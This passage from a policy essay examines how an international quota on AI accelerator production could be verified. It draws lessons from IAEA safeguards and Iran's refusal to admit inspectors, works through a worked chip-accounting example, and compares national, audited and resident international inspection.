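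The IAEA and ABACC have also inspected a process without seeing all of it. In 2004 Brazil used panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. After a dispute, the agencies agreed on methods that let them check the uranium going in and out while the centrifuges stayed hidden. Chipmakers might accept similar terms, since inspectors could count wafers, memory stacks and finished packages at the doors without learning how the production steps worked. The inspectors would still need to be confident that nothing could enter or leave the fab by a hidden route, as they did with uranium at Resende.

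### Iran's refusal to admit inspectors

South Korea delayed inspectors for about two years, and Iran has kept them out of its most important nuclear sites since June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) reports that Iran had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to the agency in February 2021. On June 12, 2025, the agency's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites.

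Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled them in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution against it.

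For a time, Iran continued to admit inspectors to sites that had not been bombed, and by February 2026 they had visited each at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28. Since then, the only inspections have been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and mid-September. At a Board meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

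Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and had verified nearly all of it. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which would be enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has also given the figure of ten. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but the agency now cannot say how much of it there is or where it is. It also does not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

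Satellite images have been a poor substitute for access. In early 2026 they showed vehicles regularly passing the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran refused the agency's request to go in and check. Satellite images would be even less useful for finding a few thousand extra accelerators at a fab, where lorries come and go every day.

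Iran argues that it cannot be expected to admit inspectors while other countries threaten to bomb the same sites. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who blames any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may explain why Iran has closed the bombed sites, but they do not explain the earlier violations. Iran abandoned the Additional Protocol four years before the war, and the Board made its finding the day before the bombing started.

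The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board did not vote to report Iran until September 9, 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four Western governments, acknowledges that the Board repeatedly put this off to give Iran more time. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the result as 23 in favour and 3 against, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and since both have a veto in the Security Council, new sanctions are unlikely.

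The threat of sanctions had also lost much of its force. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that UN sanctions on Iran, suspended under a 2015 nuclear deal, had returned in 2025. A state already under sanctions and attack has little more to lose by refusing an inspection. Taiwan or South Korea would have far more to lose, because their chipmakers depend on foreign customers and equipment.

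The IAEA has at least been able to tell other governments that it cannot verify Iran's declarations. An Iranian national inspectorate working alone could have reported that all the uranium was in place. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can act on a failure to verify, without proof that any material has gone into weapons. Negotiators on chips could copy this rule by treating a blocked inspection as a violation in itself, so that a host state could not escape a penalty by barring inspectors before they had counted anything.

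A state may also refuse inspectors because it fears how others will use their findings. In a letter to the agency, Iran complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the Iranian nuclear programme, and warned against the misuse of what inspectors learn. Whatever Iran's motives, Taiwan would have good reason to share this concern. Inspectors need to know where a fab's production lines, storerooms and power supplies are, so any inspectors from China would be collecting information that a Chinese military planner would want.

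## Designs for inspecting fabs and dividing the work

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience counting uranium and plutonium, but nobody has yet inspected a fab to enforce a chip quota. Several groups of researchers have outlined ways to do it, with more detail on what inspectors would check than on who would employ them.

### What researchers have proposed

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list a wide range of measures for chip factories. Companies at key points in the supply chain would register their plants with a central verifier and document each transfer of components. Inspectors at the fabs would use cameras, interview employees and audit inventories to confirm that a plant had the capacity it claimed and was not making or distributing chips without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants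 that make the most advanced AI chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a fab's maximum chip output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. This might expose a fab that was much larger than declared, but it would do little to enforce a quota on accelerators, because a fab that used 12% of its dies for accelerators, roughly the world average, could make about eight times as many without adding a machine.

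Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors examine a sample of chips, including some partway through production. Inspectors would check that the chips contain any security features the agreement requires, but they could also find accelerator wafers that a fab had labelled as something else.

Most of this research focuses on the data centres where chips run. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors on site to check how operators use their chips, while only three would inspect fabs. They argue that tracking every new chip from the fab onward would keep it under control, since governments could halt production at any fab they could not track. This argument addresses the technology but leaves out the institutions that would have to order the halt.

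Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how governments could check supply chains at choke points such as fabs to confirm that the hardware matches expected designs. They present this as an outline of the problem, not as a proposal. They also explain that accounting can limit what a state can hide, because if inspectors know the total supply of something AI needs and have traced most of it, only the remainder can go to undeclared uses. Secret chip production would make such an account misleading.

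*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory before an international verifier does. If the government reports the violation, the company is probably to blame, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. But a government that a firm had deceived would also stay silent, so silence alone would not prove complicity.

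The proposals differ in how clearly they specify who would employ the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart refer to international inspectors and, for testing chip designs, a small group of experts from each country. These could be one agency's staff or several governments' employees. Wasil and colleagues allow for national or international inspectors and leave the design of an agency to later research. Harack and colleagues separately discuss whether an international institution should oversee verification.

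In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation with its own inspectors, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They base this on data from 33 arms control treaties, in which multilateral treaties relied on an organisation's inspectors 47% of the time and bilateral ones 5% of the time. These figures describe what negotiators chose, which is not necessarily what worked best.

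### How much of this rests on experience

Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their ratings quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes inspections of fabs and data centres as possible now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Both ratings are judgements based on earlier research and other kinds of inspection, rather than on trials at a fab.

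Inspectors have long experience of watching factory gates. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring chip plants. The inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory. Accelerators are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, since a person could carry several in a bag.

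An American case shows how an inspection of AI hardware can go wrong. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

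If the charges are true, an inspector who counted machines and read their labels would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and checking company representatives' credentials against a list submitted in advance. The alleged smugglers were deceiving a government that wanted to catch them, but a complicit host state could issue real credentials to the people who met the inspectors.

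### A worked chip account

A chip account would track accelerators from the wafer to the buyer, much as a nuclear account tracks uranium. Suppose a host state has a quota of 80,000 accelerators a year, and one firm makes all of them at a fab and a packaging plant on the state's territory. Each accelerator needs one logic die and six HBM stacks from a foreign supplier. The firm makes 88,000 accelerators. It exports 70,000, as declared, and delivers the extra 8,000 to a buyer at home. To hide the extra accelerators, it records 8,400 good dies as scrap. It needs more than 8,000 dies because some packages fail their final tests.

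The figures in the table are invented, and they assume that the plants hold no stock at the start or end of the year.

| Entry | Declared | True | Who reports it | Who abroad could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 2,000 | 2,000 | Firm | Toolmakers, very roughly |
| Dies on those wafers (60 each) | 120,000 | 120,000 | Firm | Anyone who opens a chip and measures the die |
| Dies scrapped | 36,000 | 27,600 | Firm | Nobody |
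| Dies sent to packaging | 84,000 | 92,400 | Firm | Nobody |
| HBM stacks received | 504,000 | 554,400 | Firm | Memory supplier |
| Packages that failed tests | 4,000 | 4,400 | Firm | Nobody |
| Working accelerators | 80,000 | 88,000 | Firm | Nobody |
| Accelerators exported | 70,000 | 70,000 | Host state's customs | Foreign buyers and customs |
| Accelerators delivered at home | 10,000 | 18,000 | Firm and host state | Nobody |

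The declared figures balance at every step, and foreign buyers would confirm every exported chip. A discrepancy appears only in the memory supplier's records, which list 554,400 stacks instead of 504,000. The extra 50,400 stacks are enough for 8,400 packages, or 8,000 working accelerators at the declared failure rate.

The lie would be hard to detect from the fab's own figures. The fab declares a yield of 70% when the true yield is 77%, so an outsider would need to know the yield to within a few percentage points to notice. Inspectors could instead ask to see the scrap. The draft agreement treats a defective AI chip as a working one until someone certifies its destruction. If that rule also covered scrapped dies, the firm would have 8,400 fewer of them to show than it had declared.

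The firm could avoid that problem by reporting its scrap honestly and starting 200 extra wafers labelled as phone chips. At a yield of 70%, they would supply the same 8,400 good dies. Two hundred wafers fit in eight standard carriers. If the line started 360,000 wafers a year, inspectors who examined 1,000 at random would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one mislabelled wafer. The memory supplier's records would still show the same gap.

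### Records outside the host state's control

The memory check would work well in Taiwan, whose packaging plants buy most of their HBM from South Korean and American firms. Those plants could in turn confirm how many stacks South Korea's memory makers had shipped.

China would be much harder to check because it has its own memory maker and a stockpile. Samsung's estimated 7 million stacks from December 2024 alone would supply more than a million accelerators at six stacks each. The United States is also becoming able to make more of the accelerator at home, with TSMC's wafers in Arizona and American firms in both memory and packaging. The two governments that would run the draft agreement could therefore have the fewest foreign suppliers able to contradict them.

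*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, partly because governments would then have fewer plants to monitor. Concentration also helps in checking the chip account, because if a state can make every component itself, nobody abroad has records to compare with its declarations. Subsidies for domestic plants in the United States, China and Japan are pushing the industry to spread out.

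A foreign supplier is not fully independent either. The memory maker in the example earned money from the 50,400 extra stacks, and its government taxed the profit. The company might agree to leave the stacks out of its records, much as Japanese observers had reason to overlook violations on Soviet ships that sold whale meat to Japan. But the two firms would then have to keep matching false records in two countries, and either government could expose the other. Inspectors could make this even harder by also checking the memory plant.

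Other outsiders could supply parts of the account:

- **Toolmakers** know how many machines they have delivered to a fab. Negotiators could also require them to report how many wafers each machine has processed, if their service contracts gave them that data.
- **Design software firms** might notice an accelerator that no fab had declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to detect forbidden chip designs. It also suggests taking finished chips apart, which would reveal their die size and amount of memory.
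- **Buyers** can confirm deliveries, but many are hard to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A surplus of 8,000 could easily disappear among the other 4.5 million.

### Three ways to divide the work

The host state could inspect its plants alone, let outsiders audit its inspectors, or admit international inspectors who stay in the plants. The table compares these arrangements for the surplus of 8,000 accelerators.

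| | National inspection alone | National inspection with outside audits | International inspectors in the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspectors see | Every step, every day | National records and any measurements the auditors repeat | Every step the agreement opens to them, every day |
| What the host state can block | Any finding | Visas, surprise visits and access to original data | Entry to the plants and to undeclared sites |
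| Inspectors' salaries per plant | Paid by the host state | About $0.1 million a year for the auditors | About $4 million a year |
| Who decides whether there was a violation | Host state | Other parties, on the auditors' report | Governing body, on the inspectors' report |

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. At the top of that range, salaries for a resident team of thirty, like the one at Votkinsk, would cost about $3.9 million a year. Five auditors who visited a plant for two weeks, four times a year, would work a total of 40 weeks, which would cost about $100,000.

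Resident teams at 20 plants would cost $78 million a year in salaries, less than a tenth of 1% of what Nvidia earned in its latest quarter. Equipment, travel and production delays would add to this, but cost is not a strong argument against international inspectors. Chipmakers would worry much more about leaks.

If the host state is honest and the firm is deceiving it, national inspectors have the best chance of finding the surplus. They can count scrap, examine wafers, compare the firm's memory purchases with customs records and get a search warrant. MIRI notes that some verification methods would be overkill for domestic regulators because companies tend to be less adversarial than foreign states and less willing to break the law. Auditors might catch the national inspectors' mistakes, but a resident international team would mostly repeat the inspectors' work at about forty times the auditors'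 cost.

If the host state is complicit, national inspectors who know about the 8,400 dies report nothing, and auditors who read only the national records find no discrepancy. Auditors who also have the memory supplier's records can see the gap of 50,400 stacks without entering the country. The host state might reply that the stacks were faulty or are still in a storeroom. Auditors who can visit that week can count them, but if they have to wait three months for visas, the state has time to set up a storeroom that supports its story.

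International inspectors at the packaging plant could make their own count of the finished accelerators, so the state would have to move the surplus elsewhere. If it sent the extra dies and memory directly to an undeclared plant, the inspectors would see exactly 80,000 accelerators leave the declared one, and they too would need the supplier's records to detect the surplus.

These records would greatly strengthen either form of outside checking and would cost little to collect. With them, resident inspectors would be most useful at the packaging plants, which combine the memory and the dies. A fab needs closer attention when its host state can get memory without a foreign supplier, because the supplier's records can no longer show the surplus.

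### Certifying states rather than firms

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed another division of labour for governing civilian AI. An international body would certify states rather than individual firms, which Wasil and colleagues describe as certifying national licensing agencies. Certified states would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states AI hardware.

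Under a chip quota, the certifier might examine the Taiwanese inspectorate's legal powers, staff and budget, then leave the inspectorate to check TSMC. This would need few international staff and keep foreigners away from production lines. The penalty would also fall on the state, which could not escape it by fining TSMC.

The weakness is that a complicit state can have skilled inspectors, as the Soviet Union did on its whaling ships. In the chip example, the host state could keep its certificate while its inspectors ignored the 8,400 dies. A certificate would be more reliable if the state also had to accept surprise measurements and let foreign suppliers report their deliveries.

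Withdrawing a certificate might also be too severe a penalty to use. If other countries stopped trading chips with Taiwan, they would lose most of the world's supply. A certifier could make the threat more believable by starting with small restrictions, such as a lower quota for the following year.

### Trade secrets

Inspectors would need to know a fab's yield to check its scrap, and that information is valuable to competitors. Inspectors might also see the fab's production process or its customers' designs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that states may see verification as a threat to their security or as interference in domestic affairs, especially if information about computing capacity reveals something strategically sensitive.

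Counting what enters and leaves the packaging plant would reduce the problem, as it did at Brazil's enrichment plant. Inspectors could ask for the fab's records only when the number of memory stacks did not match the number of accelerators. They could also count military accelerators at the gate without learning where they went. That would be enough for a quota, although the draft agreement would also track each chip to a data centre.

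Harack and colleagues describe a technique for data centres that a fab could adapt. Each night, the fab would send the inspectorate a short code calculated from that day's production log. Nobody could work out the log from the code, but if the fab later changed the log, the code would no longer match. Inspectors could choose a few days at random and read those logs at the fab.

This would stop a fab from rewriting its records after learning which days the inspectors had chosen. An operator could still enter good dies as scrap, since the code would match the false entry, and inspectors would still have to count some of the scrap themselves. The cryptography is well established, but its use in a chip quota is only an idea.

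### Finding and keeping inspectors

The people best able to judge a fab's figures can earn more working for a fab than inspecting one. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare inspectors' pay with the $500,000 to $3 million that a senior engineer may earn developing frontier AI. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap for fab inspectors, since an agency would recruit them from chipmakers rather than AI companies.

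Much of the work would not require such rare skills. An inspectorate could train people to count packages and check seals, and call on a few experts when a fab reported an unusual yield. Cameras and automatic counters would reduce the number of inspectors needed. In the treaty data, organisations with their own inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

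Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company could stage a remote video inspection or use AI to generate a false feed. For data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest that the inspected state, the verifier and a third party could each supply a separate monitoring system, with an alarm if the results disagree. Three independent wafer counters would work the same way, and to avoid an alarm, a complicit state would have to tamper with at least two that it had not built.

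Nationality is harder to deal with. Someone who understands TSMC's production process has probably worked for TSMC and may still have friends there. A Chinese engineer would have no such ties, but Taiwan would see them as a security risk. Teams of mixed nationality would help with both problems, especially if the leader came from a third country, as the ECB requires for its banking teams. The host state could reject individual inspectors but not a whole nationality, since that would let it exclude all the inspectors likely to be strict.

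Inspectors' next jobs could also affect their judgement. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Such a limit also means that inspectors will eventually need other jobs, and the plants they have inspected are obvious employers. Permanent careers would reduce the temptation to favour those plants, although inspectors would then need to rotate between plants to avoid becoming too close to one of them.

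The agency could instead ban departing inspectors from working for chipmakers for two years and pay them during that time. With 600 inspectors on seven-year terms, about 86 would leave each year. Paying each of them $130,000 a year for two years would cost about $22 million a year in total. It is unclear whether this would be worth the money, since the study of American bank examiners found no sign that later jobs in finance explained their leniency.

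### When a state refuses access

Baker and colleagues argue that if a host state refuses to let inspectors in, other states could presume that it is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. They could presume this even if the host state argues that refusal does not prove a violation.

Fabs will sometimes have good reasons to delay inspectors, such as a chemical leak. A fixed deadline for access would make these cases easier to judge. If inspectors had their own cameras at the exits, a plant could close a room for a day without creating a gap in the count. A state that also turned off the cameras would have a much weaker excuse.

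For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. The verifier could ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause in the use of AI chips or impose a partial penalty. Inspectors at a fab could use a similar sequence to respond to a small gap in the memory records without accusing the government of cheating.

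If monitoring failed, the draft agreement would require the plant to stop making AI chips. But the host state could offer to keep the lines running for other products while it decided which wafers counted as AI chips. A simpler response would be for other countries to stop supplying high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This would disrupt the production of accelerators without affecting most other products, but it would not work against a state with its own HBM supply.

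### Great powers and the final decision

Even good evidence may have no effect if a powerful state protects the violator. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that governments did not request challenge inspections when a great power was the suspected state's patron. They therefore propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the data leads to an inspection without any government making an accusation.

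In the chip example, the agreement could require an inspection whenever foreign memory deliveries exceeded declared use by more than 2%. The gap in the example was 10%, well above that threshold. This trigger would help a small country that suspected a violation in Arizona but did not want to accuse the United States. But it would produce false alarms if suppliers and packaging plants recorded the same delivery in different months, so negotiators would have to agree on how to date each shipment.

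Even if an automatic trigger began an investigation, the United States or China could veto its finding under the draft agreement's rules. Negotiators could reverse the rule, so that the inspectorate's finding stood unless every member of the governing body voted to overturn it. The World Trade Organization adopts its dispute panels' reports this way, but the United States still halted the organisation's appeals body in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges. A chip inspectorate would therefore need similar protection from vetoes for its budget and senior appointments, and a great power might refuse to join on those terms.

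If neither power would give up its veto, the inspectorate could at least send its measurements to every party at the same time. Governments could then respond without waiting for a verdict. For example, the Netherlands could stop supplying spare parts to a fab in Arizona even if the United States vetoed a ruling against the fab.
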